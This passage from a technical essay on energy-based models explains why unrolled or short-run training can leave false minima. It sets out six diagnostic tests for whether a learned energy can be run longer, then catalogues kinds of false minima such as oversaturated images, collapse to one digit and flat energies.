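Suppose training requires the correct answer, 3, after both two and three steps. The third step must then leave the run at 3, so the slope there must be zero, which means m = 3. Reaching 3 from 0 in two steps then requires ηa = 1. For two general run lengths K and L, the condition is (1 − ηa)^K = (1 − ηa)^L, and ηa = 1 is again the only useful solution unless both lengths are odd. In that case, ηa = 2 with m = 1.5 also works, and the run alternates between 0 and 3 forever.

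Random starts have a similar effect. Write w for (1 − ηa)^K, the share of the starting position that is left after K steps. The end point is

y_K = w × y₀ + (1 − w) × m.

It can equal 3 for two different starts only if w = 0 and therefore m = 3.

Both arguments assume that the curvature can adjust until the fit is exact. If ηa is fixed at 0.5, the best compromise between two and three steps is m ≈ 3.67. With two steps at that value, random starts with mean zero and variance v don't move the minimum, because the average squared error, ((1 − w)m − 3)² + w²v, is still lowest at m = 4, where it equals v/16. A real network must fit many inputs and thousands of directions with one step size, so it may well be unable to make ηa equal to 1 in all of them.

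Belanger and colleagues put a loss on every step, which also forces m = 3 when the fit is exact. With ηa fixed at 0.5 and their weighting of the steps, however, training moves the minimum to about 4.36, because the first step falls short of 3 and moving the minimum further away lengthens it.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Two numbers determine the slope of a quadratic energy everywhere, so fitting the slope in one region also determines it in every other region. A deep network can fit the slope in one region without fitting it elsewhere.

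Take η = 1 and let all the training runs start between −1 and 1. Give the energy the slope

- y − 3 for y up to 1,
- 2y − 4 for y between 1 and 2.5,
- 6 − 2y for y above 2.5.

Every training run lands exactly on 3 at its first step and stays there because the slope is zero. The loss is zero for every training start and every number of steps, so this energy passes both tests that determined the quadratic. But 3 is a local maximum, and a run that starts at 3.01 triples its distance from 3 at each step. The energy has a minimum at 2, where it is 0.5 lower than at 3, and it falls without limit to the right of 3. The training runs jump over the dip at 2 without ever evaluating a slope there.

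The guarantee would hold for any energy if training reached zero loss from every possible start, because K steps from any start would then end at 3. A run of K + 1 steps that starts at 3 would be back at 3 after K steps, so it would end one step on from 3. Its last K steps would also end at 3, wherever the first step led. One step from 3 would therefore lead back to 3, so the slope there would be zero. Every other run would reach 3 by step K and stay there.

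In high dimensions, Gaussian starts almost never land near the answer, although in principle they can land anywhere. A vector of 50,277 standard Gaussian numbers has a length close to 224, and its distance from any fixed point is almost never much smaller than that. When K is 2, training evaluates the slope at the random start and at one point on the way. Unless these intermediate points happen to fall near the answer, the slope there is whatever the network extrapolates.

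### Step size and energy scale

In the quadratic example, η and a appear only as a product, so halving the step size and doubling the curvature gives the same run. More generally, for any energy E, descending on cE with step size η/c visits the same points as descending on E with step size η. Training can therefore compensate for almost any choice of step size by rescaling the energy.

Du and colleagues tested this on vector addition in 2022. They trained models with step sizes from 10 to 1,000, and the error on problems as hard as those in training stayed between 0.0003 and 0.0004. On harder problems it ranged from 0.0020 to 0.0025. Gladstone and colleagues observed the rescaling directly when smaller step sizes led to larger gradients. They needed step sizes of 30,000 for video and between 5 and 500 for text, because with smaller ones the gradients kept growing until training became unstable.

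The step size also sets the size of the energy differences. For the quadratic with its minimum at 3 and ηa = 1, a run from 0 lowers the energy by 9/(2η), which is 4.5 if η is 1 and 0.045 if η is 100. Both energies give the same answers, but they define very different densities exp(−E). In some systems, the step size is also learned, as in the unrolling scheme described in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025), so the scale of the energy is arbitrary even within one training run.

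The weights are fixed after training, so changing the step size changes the answer. With m = 4 and ηa = 0.5, halving the step size puts the run at 1.75 after two steps. Doubling the number of steps as well gives 2.73 rather than 3. Doubling the step size instead takes the run to 4 in one step. Even with the correct energy, where m = 3 and ηa = 1, the step size can increase only so far. At twice the training step size the run jumps between 0 and 6, and at larger step sizes it diverges. In the example with the hill at 3, halving the step size takes a run from 0 to 1.5 and then into the minimum at 2.

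Smaller steps follow the energy more closely, but this makes them safer only if the energy is right between the points visited in training. Du and colleagues adjusted the step size at test time until the energy fell smoothly, and harder problems needed smaller steps. A smooth fall means that the steps are small enough for the curvature, but the run may not be approaching the answer. In the example with m = 4, the energy also falls smoothly as the run passes 3.

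### Truncated backpropagation

Backpropagation through K steps stores every step, so memory use grows in proportion to K. A common way to reduce it is to cut the gradient off before the last few steps. In 2022, Du and colleagues backpropagated through only the last of their five steps. On shortest paths, memory use fell to about a third, training became faster, and the error changed only slightly, from 0.0287 to 0.0274.

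Truncation changes which slopes training can correct. It doesn't change the loss, so an energy with zero loss still has zero loss. Suppose K is 2, η is 1, the target is 3 and the first step goes the wrong way, from 0 to −5. Full backpropagation can correct the slope at 0. Truncated backpropagation holds −5 fixed and adjusts the slope there until the last step covers the remaining 8 units. The slope at 0 changes only as a side effect, because the same weights produce the slopes at both points.

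Chen and colleagues use much longer runs but backpropagate through only part of each. They divide a run into segments, which they call iterations. The first segment has 7 to 15 descent steps and later ones have 15 to 21, with gradients flowing only through the last seven steps of each. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, but no gradient passes between them. Training with "four iterations" on Sudoku therefore means up to 78 steps, unless the run settles earlier. Most of those steps receive no gradient, and they note that a single run supervises only a limited region.

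Their scheme covers the region that two-step training misses. The decoded answer has to be right in the last seven states of every segment, so an energy that passes through the right answer and then drifts away incurs a loss in a later segment. This is like requiring the quadratic example to be right after both two and three steps. The scheme probably helps explain why their accuracy kept rising beyond the training length. However, the loss applies only to the decoded answer, so the internal state can still move as long as the answer stays the same.

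They also added a loss that favors settling when a run's answer is correct and penalizes it when the answer is wrong, because recurrent reasoners can settle on either. Without this loss, single-run accuracy on Sudoku fell from 99.0% to 45.3%. Replacing it with a separately learned halting signal gave 92.4%, which means that much of the drop came from the lack of a halting signal in training rather than from the energy's shape.

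### Matching answers and matching averages

The formula for the end point of an unrolled run has the same form as the result for short sampling runs on a Gaussian. The correct answer replaces the data variance, and the minimum replaces the steady-state variance.

Short-run sampling and unrolled training differ in how they treat any effect of the starting point that remains after the last step. In short-run sampling, this effect counts towards the averages that training matches. In unrolled training from random starts, it varies from run to run, and every difference from the answer adds to the loss. Unrolled training therefore pushes the result to depend less on the start, a pressure that short-run sampling lacks. The pressure is weaker when the start is fixed or is a good first guess from another network.

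Unrolled training also gives more information about single outputs, because a low loss means that individual answers are close to correct under the training regime. This makes it harder to judge a change in run length from averages alone. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) trains an image energy with 40 sampling steps and generates with 60, and its images eventually score better than those of comparable diffusion models without guidance. That score is most of what matters for an image generator, but a puzzle solver needs each answer to remain correct after the extra 20 steps.

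Training the end point to match individual answers works poorly when an input has several correct ones. If the training data give 1 and 5 equally often as the answer to the same input, the end point with the lowest average squared error is 3, which is never correct. A sampler can produce both 1 and 5. Gladstone and colleagues found that their method produced blurred images from captions that fit many different pictures.

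Chen and colleagues met a similar problem with the N-Queens puzzle, where the goal is to place chess queens so that none attacks another. The puzzle often has several solutions. On an 8 by 8 board, a version that compared each run with one stored solution was right 72% of the time. Comparing each run with the closest known solution instead raised accuracy to 100%.

### Does the loss make the energy convex around the answer?

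Gladstone and colleagues argue that unrolled training makes the energy convex around the correct answer, like a bowl, so that only real data have low energy. They attribute the blurred images to this convexity, suggesting that the bowls around several pictures merge into one. The blur is weak evidence for the claim, because a squared-error loss favours the average of those pictures whatever the shape of the energy.

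The one-dimensional examples show that low loss does not guarantee convexity. The upside-down parabola is convex nowhere, and the energy with the hill has a maximum exactly at the answer. The energy with m = 4 is convex everywhere, but its minimum is in the wrong place. All three have zero loss from their training starts.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. If a start moves slightly, the end point moves by that amount times

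(1 − ηE″(y₀)) × (1 − ηE″(y₁)) × … × (1 − ηE″(y_K₋₁)),

where E″ is the curvature. Runs from different starts can reach the same answer only if this product is close to zero. At least one factor must then be small, which means that the curvature at that point is close to 1/η and therefore positive. Random starts thus favour a convex energy somewhere along the way to the answer. The curvature at the end point y_K is missing from the product, and one strongly curved step is enough to make up for others that curve the wrong way.

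Convexity near the answer isn't enough to establish the second half of the claim, that only real data have low energy. The answer loss never compares the energies of two candidates. Their difference equals the net change in energy along any path between them, and most of that path may lie in regions that no training run reached. Choosing the lowest-energy result worked well for Chen and colleagues on Sudoku, but the answer loss doesn't guarantee this.

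Evidence from trained networks is mixed. In 2022, Du and colleagues plotted the energy of candidate answers against their error on several numerical tasks. Lower energy generally went with smaller error, but they stressed that their training doesn't guarantee a smooth energy. Gladstone and colleagues say smooth, convex energies are hard to achieve on real problems. They report that without added noise, training often covers only the paths that lead straight to the minimum and leaves other regions poorly defined. This is one reason they use replay buffers and random step sizes as well as noise.

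Belanger and colleagues tried to guarantee that the energy was convex by restricting the network's weights. On a task that labels who does what to whom in a sentence, the convex energy scored 80.3 and the unrestricted one 80.7. On the depth images they couldn't get reasonable results, because the restriction kept the network's filters from detecting edges. A convex energy has no separate false minima, but after training with a fixed start and a fixed number of steps, its only minimum can still be in the wrong place, for example at 4 when the answer is 3.

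## How to test whether an energy can be run longer

A low training loss leaves most of the energy function unchecked, whether training used short-run sampling or unrolling. The function therefore has to be tested before it is run for longer or from new starting points. Each of the six tests below can miss a fault that another one catches.

### What happened to the restricted Boltzmann machines

Decelle and colleagues ran several of these tests on a large set of restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, and every unit is 0 or 1. Its energy is a weighted sum with one term for each unit and one for each visible-hidden pair. A sampling step redraws all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the new hidden ones.

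In the main experiments, every training run started from a random configuration, so that training and testing used the same procedure. Each model trained for about 200,000 updates, with 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 sampling steps per update. On handwritten digits, training took less than an hour with 10 steps and about two days with 10,000. Decelle and colleagues saved copies of each model during training, sampled each copy for up to 100,000 steps, and compared 1,000 generated examples with 1,000 real ones as sampling proceeded. They report nine datasets but list only eight, including handwritten digits, clothing, faces, toys and human genomes.

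The measures of sample quality included correlations between pairs of units, how well a mixture of real and generated samples compressed, and how often an example's nearest neighbour was a generated sample. If generated samples are indistinguishable from real ones, this should happen about half the time.

After training, sample quality improved until the sampling run was as long as those used in training, then got worse. It peaked at 10 steps for the model trained with 10, at 100 for the model trained with 100, and so on. Agoritsas and colleagues later explained this with a theorem. At the same point, the estimated log-likelihood of the samples rose above that of the data. As runs continued past it, the samples became more probable under the model and less like the data.

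Early in training there was no peak, and quality levelled off in long runs. The peak appeared after about 1,000 updates in the model trained with 10 steps, and only after about 100,000 updates in the model trained with 10,000 steps. By then, each model's mixing time had grown past the number of steps it was trained with. A model can therefore pass these tests halfway through training and fail them at the end, so the tests need to use the final weights.

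### Why likelihood alone misleads

The contrastive-divergence model that never produced a digit from noise still had a high estimated log-likelihood. Log-likelihood measures how much probability the steady state assigns to real data, regardless of how long a sampler takes to reach that state. Decelle and colleagues repeat the usual explanation for the failure, that contrastive divergence creates an energy well around each data point and leaves high barriers between the wells.

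Even with a perfect sampler, a model can have a good likelihood and still produce mostly bad samples. Suppose a model produces realistic images 1% of the time and garbage the other 99%. Its density at a real image is still at least 1% of a perfect model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or about 4.6. A difference this small is easy to overlook when comparing models of images with hundreds of pixels.

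The likelihood is also only an estimate, because it depends on the normalizing constant Z, which must itself be estimated. The standard method moves samples from a distribution that is easy to sample to the model's distribution, through thousands of intermediate temperatures. If the samples miss a large low-energy region, the estimate of Z is too small and the likelihood too high. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024) warns that slow mixing can make such estimates meaningless on strongly clustered data.

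Comparing the likelihoods of samples and data avoids the problem with Z, because log Z cancels:

(mean log p of the samples) − (mean log p of the data) = (mean energy of the data) − (mean energy of the samples).

For a restricted Boltzmann machine, the energy here is the one that remains after summing over the hidden units. The right-hand side is d, the energy balance that training keeps near zero. Any balanced training should therefore produce a crossing at the training length, so only the behaviour after the crossing is informative.

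### Test 1: run far past the training length

The test is to change only the number of steps, keeping the starting points, step size, noise and update rule exactly as they were in training. Outputs are recorded at the training length and at 10, 100 and 1,000 times that length, with some points in between, and their quality is plotted against the number of steps on a logarithmic axis. If the energy can be run longer, the curve rises and then stays level. A peak near the training length means the good results depend on stopping there.

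One quality measure is not enough. In Decelle and colleagues' genome experiments, some copies reproduced correlations among two and three genes well but did poorly on the nearest-neighbour measure. On faces, most of their measures showed the peak, but the one based on spatial frequencies did not.

*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, from October 2026, also shows the need for several measures. It trains a deep energy with 40 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tests it with up to 120. The gap between generated and real images was smallest at 60 steps, at 3.82, and then grew. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images easily, kept rising. The paper's explanation is that samples concentrate in the densest regions, so single images look sharper and more typical while the set loses variety.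 Someone who looked only at individual images would conclude that longer runs were better.

The best run length was 60 steps rather than 40, possibly because training used a replay buffer, so many training samples had taken more than 40 steps in total. The longest run was only three times the training length, too short to show where the samples would eventually settle.

A flat curve can also mean that the run is stuck. Decelle and colleagues trained a model using contrastive divergence with 100 steps, then sampled from it starting at real digits. The samples stayed close to their original digits for about 3,000 steps, or 30 times the training length, but then stopped looking like digits. A test that stopped at 10 times the training length would have missed this failure.

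### Test 2: start from noise and from real data

One test is to run two sets of chains with identical settings, one from the noise used in training and one from held-out real examples, and plot the same measures for both. If the steady state matches the data, the curve for chains started from data should be level from the first step, and the curve for chains started from noise should rise to meet it. The step where they merge estimates how long the sampler takes to produce samples that no longer depend on where it started. Decelle and colleagues treat it as a safe upper bound on the number of steps needed for each training update.

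In the Gaussian example with a learned stiffness of 1.96, a run started from noise has the correct variance of 1 at the training length. The error is visible at that length only in a run started from data, whose variance has fallen to 0.58. In longer runs, both variances converge to the same wrong value.

The digit models behaved similarly. Decelle and colleagues took a model trained with 100-step runs from random starts and ran it for almost 200,000 steps from both noise and real digits. Both sets became almost entirely vertical 1s. If the curves never merge, as with their contrastive-divergence model trained with 10-step runs, the starting point still affects the result and neither curve describes the steady state.

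Two curves can also merge before the sampler has explored all the basins. The Gelman-Rubin statistic, often used to compare chains, is close to 1 when the variation between chains is no larger than the variation within them would predict. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies it to a distribution with separate components. When the chains explored different components, the statistic correctly indicated a problem. When they all explored the same one, it fell below the usual warning thresholds. A sampler can get stuck like this even in two dimensions. In *Local Learning Rules for Out-of-Equilibrium Physical Generative Models* (2025), a long run stayed in one of a learned energy's two basins.

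Varied starting points reduce this risk. *Preconditioned Implicit Midpoint Langevin Sampling for Non-Smooth Bayesian Imaging* (2026), which samples possible reconstructions of a degraded image, uses eight starting images, including a blank image, the degraded image itself, two uniform images and a checkerboard. The Gelman-Rubin statistic for individual pixels was at most 1.002, close to the ideal value of 1, but the average brightness of the whole image was still changing slowly. The statistic is therefore worth computing for global properties such as brightness, contrast and energy, as well as for single pixels.

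In *MCMC Should Mix* (2020), Nijkamp, Gao and colleagues tested a deep energy this way after redesigning it to make sampling easier. They trained it as a correction to another image generator and sampled in that generator's internal space. On photographs of house numbers, 64 chains of 2,000 steps had an average statistic of 1.13, below the paper's limit of 1.2, while chains that sampled the pixels directly failed.

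They also pooled the images from a single long chain. After 10,000 samples, these scored 48.7 on the measure of the gap to real images, close to the 48.0 from many separate chains. This is a useful extra check because a chain that stays in one basin cannot match the variety of many independent ones. The paper acknowledges that image quality was still mediocre, so good mixing doesn't imply good samples.

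### Test 3: compare the energy of outputs and held-out data

This test compares the energies of the model's outputs with those of held-out real examples at each run length from the first test, using plots of both distributions and their means. In a good model, the energy of runs from noise falls to the level of the data and stays there. If it crosses that level and keeps falling, the model assigns lower energy to its own outputs than to real examples. Decelle and colleagues found this in models trained with runs shorter than the mixing time, and Nijkamp and colleagues had found it earlier in image networks.

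A lasting gap in average energy between long runs and the data is a failure whether the runs end below the data or above it. For the one-dimensional Gaussian, the average energy is half the stiffness times the variance, and very long runs end at 0.5 in both of the following cases. With a stiffness of 1.96, the data average 0.98, so the runs end below the data. With the stiffness of 0.314 learned from starts at zero, the data average 0.157, so the runs end above the data.

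The comparison works only if the sampler adds the right amount of noise. In a correct Gaussian model of 3,072 independent numbers, typical data have an energy about 1,536 units above the minimum, since each number contributes half a unit on average. Plain descent would reach energies far below those of the data and make a correct model look wrong. In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues avoided this mistake in their long runs on flower photographs by using Langevin dynamics with an accept-or-reject test.

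Held-out examples matter because an overfitted network gives lower energy to its training examples than to new ones. Plotting the training examples as a third group distinguishes overfitting from a bad steady state. Equal energies don't prove the outputs are realistic, since very different images can have the same energy.

### Test 4: measure how quickly the run forgets

The autocorrelation of a quantity is its correlation with its own value t steps later. If m is the quantity and m̄ its long-run average, then

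ρ(t) = C(t)/C(0), where C(t) is the average of (m(s + t) − m̄)(m(s) − m̄) over the steps s.

The autocorrelation starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the run's state depends less on its earlier state. Decelle and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 steps or so, computed the autocorrelation for the visible units, and fitted a curve of the form A exp(−t/τ), where τ is the estimated mixing time for those units. A new run typically takes a few times τ to reach the steady state.

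The energy is a convenient quantity to track when estimating how many independent samples a run contains. *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention* (2026) gives a simple method, although its energy comes from stored sequences instead of training. It runs 5,000 steps, drops the first 2,000, and sums the energy's autocorrelation until it falls below 0.05, which gave an autocorrelation time of 76 to 122 steps. Dividing the remaining 3,000 steps by that time gives an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

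The result is good if τ is much shorter than the run and stays the same when the measurement begins later. Decelle and colleagues checked this for two models trained for about 40,600 updates each. For the model trained with 10,000 steps per update, the autocorrelation curves were identical for all measurements that began at least 500 steps into the run. For the model trained with 10 steps per update, the autocorrelation fell more slowly with every later start they tried. A run like this is still far from its steady state, so any single figure for its mixing time would be misleading.

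Autocorrelation covers only the regions that the run visited, so it can fall quickly while the run remains in one basin. If the data form known clusters, one can count how often a run jumps between them. Béreux and colleagues did this with 1,000 chains on each of three datasets with two or three clusters. Ordinary sampling rarely produced even one jump in 10,000 steps, and they estimated that sampling the clusters in the right proportions would take at least 1 to 10 million steps.

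The flip rate, the average fraction of units that change from one step to the next, is a warning sign that takes less computation to check. Süleymanoğlu (2026), in *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models*, shows that this rate goes to zero if the inputs to the units keep growing at a fixed temperature. A rate near zero means the sampler has frozen. A high rate is only weak evidence that the sampler is moving between different digits, since pixels can flicker while the image remains the same digit.

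*Event Generation with Parallel Langevin Sampling and Learned Stein Diagnostics* (2026) uses a newer measure that compares samples directly with the energy. If x comes from the distribution exp(−E)/Z, then for any suitable smooth vector function f,

mean of [∇·f(x) − f(x)·∇E(x)] = 0.

A second network learns an f that makes this mean over the samples as far from zero as possible, under a limit on the size of f. The resulting value measures how far the samples are from the steady state and can be computed without Z. On a Gaussian example with a known answer, the learned value closely followed the exact one. Because the measure uses only the slopes at the sampled points, it can easily miss a separate basin that no sample reached. It also compares the samples only with the energy, so it cannot show whether the energy fits the data.

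### Test 5: vary the noise and the step size

The first four tests can all pass even when the sampler has the wrong steady state. *Preconditioned Implicit Midpoint Langevin Sampling for Non-Smooth Bayesian Imaging* warns that convergence diagnostics apply to the chain as implemented and do not bound the error from a finite step size.

One way to check for this error is to halve the step size η and double the number of steps, which keeps the total time the same. The standard deviation of the noise must also shrink by a factor of √2 to keep the same effective temperature. If the results barely change, the step size is probably small enough. If they change a lot, the earlier results depended on where the larger steps landed. The energy with a hill at 3 fails this test, although it passes every run-length test at its training step size.

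The next test is to change only the noise, which changes the effective temperature. With less noise, samples should move towards lower energies, and in a good model they should stay realistic as they become less varied. If a small reduction already produces extreme colours or meaningless answers, there are bad low-energy regions close to those the sampler normally visits. In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues recommend noise about as large as the spread of the data in their narrowest direction. For images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from −1 to 1, they found that noise of about 0.015 per step was effective. With much less noise than the energy requires, the sampler mostly does gradient descent, and the test results don't describe exp(−E).

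*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* offers a partial example, raising its ImageNet model's step size from 500 to 1,500 while keeping 40 steps and fixed noise. As with longer runs, the images became easier to recognise and less varied. With the noise fixed, a larger step size makes the run travel further and also lowers its effective temperature, here to about a third if the steps are small enough for the formula to hold, so the sweep can't show which of the two caused the change.

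### Test 6: start from unusual points and search for low energy

All the earlier tests follow the ordinary sampler, which may never find a deep minimum far from its usual path. The last test deliberately searches for such minima. Good starting points include blank images, checkerboards, images with extreme contrast, examples from other datasets and outputs of other models. From each one, the tester lowers the energy as far as possible, using descent without noise, different step sizes, momentum and many restarts. The search should stay within the range of values that real inputs can take, unless the deployed system has no such limit.

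How to interpret the results depends on whether the energy is an objective to minimise or defines a probability density. If it is an objective, a single wrong answer with lower energy than every correct one proves that the global minimum is wrong. If it defines a density, minima with lower energy than typical data are normal, as the Gaussian calculation showed, so the test is whether a low-energy point is unrealistic and whether a run with the correct noise stays near it.

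Unusual examples can also test an energy without any search. The ImageNet paper compared the energies of ImageNet photographs with those of photographs from four other collections. A random ImageNet photograph had the lower energy 90% of the time against pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but only 64% of the time against either of two collections of scenes. The average over all four was 72%, better than for the three diffusion models in the comparison, but more than a quarter of the pairs were still in the wrong order. These were ordinary photographs, so a search that targets the energy directly would be a harder test.

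A map of the minima shows how they are related. In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues collected many samples that had settled, sorted them by energy, and started runs from one sample with an artificial pull towards another. If a run reached the other sample, they put both in the same basin. The map records each basin's lowest energy, its number of samples, and the lowest known barrier to its neighbours. In their map of a convergent model of flower photographs, the basins had recognisable content. The same method helps show whether a suspicious minimum is a narrow dip or a large region that many runs will reach.

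A false minimum may still exist even if a search finds none. The report should give the number of starts, the number of steps and the methods used, so that others can judge how thorough the search was.

### Energies that are only minimised

When a system uses an energy E(x, y) only to find answers, the steady state doesn't matter, so the tests for mixing don't apply. The other tests still apply, with a task checker in place of the sample statistics. The checker can be a program that verifies a Sudoku, or a comparison with a stored correct answer. It checks each run separately, which gives much stronger evidence than an average over a set of images.

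The first test is to plot accuracy against the number of steps. Counting the answers that change from right to wrong also helps, because average accuracy can rise despite these losses. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on Sudoku improved when they ran more steps than in training, so their energy passes the accuracy test within the range they tried.

In the second test, some runs start from the usual noise and others start near the correct answer. The runs that start near the answer should move to it and stay there. Starting exactly at the answer is not enough, because a run would also stay there if the answer were a local maximum, as in the example with the hill at 3. If the energy is defined over an internal state, as in the system by Chen and colleagues, many states may decode to the same answer. In that case, states from successful runs can serve as starting points.

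Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, tested whether networks that repeat an update until their internal state settles reach the same final state from different starts. The network solves two problems from the usual start, then solves each again starting from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the new and original final states for each problem, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. On tasks such as mazes, models with high scores generally kept improving with more steps, while models with low scores got worse beyond the training length. These networks need not follow the slope of any energy, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned energies. The score is also unsuitable when a problem has several correct answers, because different final states can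 all be right.

Comparing the energy of each wrong output with that of a correct answer to the same problem shows whether the energy function or the search is at fault. If the wrong output has lower energy, the energy function is at fault, and a better search will tend to favour the wrong output. If the correct answer has lower energy, the search failed to find it, and more steps or restarts may help. A total error rate combines these two cases, which need different remedies.

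One can measure the size of the gradient and how much the answer still changes from step to step, instead of autocorrelation. If the run has to stay on a surface, such as the sphere that Chen and colleagues use, only the part of the gradient along the surface needs to vanish. A run can settle on a wrong answer, so a stopping rule based on the gradient needs a separate check for correctness. The step-size test is simpler without noise, because halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should give the same answer. Correct answers to other problems are good starting points in the search for low energy, because they look plausible but are usually wrong for the current problem.

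### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality peaks near the training length | Training shorter than the mixing time | Start from held-out data |
| Runs from noise and data never merge | High barriers or very slow mixing | Count jumps between known groups |
| The two curves merge at poor quality | Wrong steady state | Compare output and data energies |
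| Output energy keeps falling below the data | Unrealistic low-energy regions, or too little noise | Repeat with correct noise and an accept-or-reject test |
| High likelihood but poor samples | Barriers, a small share of good samples, or a bad estimate of Z | Long runs from noise |
| Autocorrelation falls more slowly the later it is measured | Run still far from its steady state | Longer runs from varied starts |
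| Autocorrelation falls quickly but no jumps occur | Run confined to one basin | Starts in other basins |
| Results change when the step size is halved and the noise matched | Steps too large | Still smaller steps |
| Images sharpen but variety falls | Concentration in a few regions, or lower effective temperature | Vary noise and run length separately |
| Wrong answer has lower energy than the correct one | Faulty energy | Search for more such answers |
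| Correct answer has lower energy than the output | Failed search | More steps or restarts |

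## The kinds of false minimum

A failed test shows that an energy function is low in the wrong places, and the kind of false minimum found there is a clue to what went wrong in training. Some false minima are garish pictures. Others are good digits that appear far too often, or Sudoku grids with two cells swapped.

### Oversaturated images

In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues started long runs at real photographs of flowers. When the energy function had been trained with 100-step runs from noise, the flowers turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy. With a convergent energy function, the runs settled at realistic flowers. Starting at real photographs ruled out poor starting points as the cause of the oversaturation, and an accept-or-reject test removed the error from the finite step size. The oversaturated images are therefore low-energy points of the first function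 itself.

The same paper shows long sampling runs on three networks from earlier work: the scoring network (or critic) of a Wasserstein GAN trained on flowers, a related flower model called WINN, and the energy that Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch trained on ImageNet in 2019. All three produced unrealistic images. The critic wasn't trained to be a density, and the paper includes it only for reference. But a critic learns by comparing photographs with a generator's images, without any sampling runs, so short sampling runs in training can't be the only cause of the unrealistic images. A network that has learned to score photographs above one set of fakes can give an even better score to images outside both sets.

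The paper traces oversaturation to a density that is too sharply concentrated. That explains why long runs go too far, but not why they go towards strong colour and contrast. They probably do so partly because the same error in the energy's slope moves the minimum further in these directions. Photographs differ far more in overall brightness and colour than in any one pattern of fine texture, so an energy that fits them must rise slowly as brightness or colour changes. In a Gaussian model, the stiffness in each direction is one over the variance of the data. If training leaves an error s in the slope, the minimum moves by s divided by the stiffness, or s times the variance. When brightness has 100 times the variance of a texture pattern, the same error moves the brightness minimum 100 times as far.

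Convolution makes such errors larger. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a colour shift across the whole image changes a filter's response in the same way everywhere, and the changes add up. An image of 32 by 32 pixels produces about a thousand small changes with the same sign.

Contrast has a further weakness, which is easiest to see in a network built only from weighted sums and rectifiers (units that pass positive inputs and block negative ones). If the network has no constant offsets, then for any c > 0,

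E(cx) = c E(x).

With pixel values from −1 to 1, x = 0 is a uniform grey image, and multiplying by c raises the contrast. Raising the contrast of any image with negative energy therefore lowers its energy in proportion, without limit. Offsets disturb this linear relationship near grey, but at high enough contrast the energy changes linearly again, and it can rise or fall. Training raises the energy of high-contrast images only when its samples have too much contrast, and short runs tuned to stop at the data rarely produce such samples. If the code clips pixels to their allowed range, a run that follows the falling energy ends with many pixels at the extremes, which is called saturation.

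This account is easy to check on a particular model by multiplying a held-out photograph by factors from 1 to 2 and plotting the energy. If the energy keeps falling as the factor rises, the energy function has this fault.

### One good digit, over and over

A false minimum can look like a good sample. In a course project, *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs*, Gagnon and Lajoie (2022) trained a small convolutional energy function on handwritten digits and varied the noise during sampling. With low noise, each chain settled at a digit near its starting point, but with high noise, every chain quickly ended at a 9 wherever it started. All digits should be about equally likely, so the energy function gave them the wrong relative probabilities, even though each 9 was a good sample.

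Gagnon and Lajoie suggest that the 9 is the global minimum because it shares strokes with so many other digits. When training lowers the energy of a 4 or a 7, the shared filters lower the energy of 9s too. The explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and the width of a basin may matter as much as its depth. Noise moves chains towards high-probability basins, and a broad basin can hold a lot of probability without containing the lowest point.

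Which digit the samples collapse to seems to depend on the model. In the restricted Boltzmann machine that Decelle and colleagues tested, long runs ended almost entirely in vertical 1s. Even a perfect energy could have its lowest point at a 1, because handwritten 1s resemble each other more than other digits do. A correct density therefore packs their tenth of the probability into a smaller region, which makes the density there higher. Plain descent with restarts would then favour 1s, so a collapse is evidence against the energy only if the sampler uses the right amount of noise.

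Decelle and colleagues' sampler redraws each unit from its exact conditional probability. It has no step size or noise level that could be set wrongly, so their collapse shows a bad steady state. The case of the 9s is less certain because Gagnon and Lajoie followed a method that sets step size and noise independently, so their chains may sample a much steeper energy than the network's own.

### Flat energies

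A flat energy function has the same value at every point. A run started from noise stays noise, and a run started from a photograph keeps the photograph while grain builds up on it. The problem can be detected from the average size of the gradient during sampling, which shrinks towards zero, but not from the training loss, because the balance d stays at zero.

Nijkamp and colleagues found this collapse when the noise was low and runs started from data or from persistent chains. A one-dimensional Gaussian shows why data starts lead to it. Let the data have variance c, let the energy be ½Jx², and take K descent steps from each data point without noise. Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηJ, so the gradient of the loss with respect to J is

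½c − ½c(1 − ηJ)^(2K).

If J is positive and the steps are small enough not to overshoot, the samples end closer to zero than the data, so the gradient is positive and training lowers J. If J is negative, the samples end further out and training raises J. For any number of steps, training therefore brings J to 0, where the energy is flat.

Suppose the sampler in this example adds a fraction τ of the noise variance that correct Langevin sampling requires. Runs that start from the data keep the variance c only if the stiffness J equals τ/c, so training settles at that value. Full noise gives the correct stiffness, 1/c, a tenth of the noise variance gives a tenth of the stiffness, and no noise gives zero energy. When τ is small but nonzero, the energy still has its minimum in the right place, so it could serve as an objective to minimise, but exp(−E) is much too broad.

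With persistent chains, the collapse comes only after the network has learned recognisable features, so an early checkpoint can be much more useful than the final one.

Starting training chains at real data doesn't always produce a flat energy. Gagnon and Lajoie trained an energy function on digits, using chains that began at real images and returned to them from time to time. After training, a chain of 10,000 steps from a real digit stayed on that digit, while chains from random noise never reached a sensible image. They conclude that training had built high walls around the data and left the rest of the energy malformed. The claim about walls is convincing. On a flat energy, even noise of 0.005 per step would add up to 0.5 per pixel over 10,000 steps, enough to spoil the digit visibly, so something held it in place. But chains from noise would fail whether the energy away from the data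 was flat or hilly, so we can't tell from their failure which it was.

### Holes far from the data

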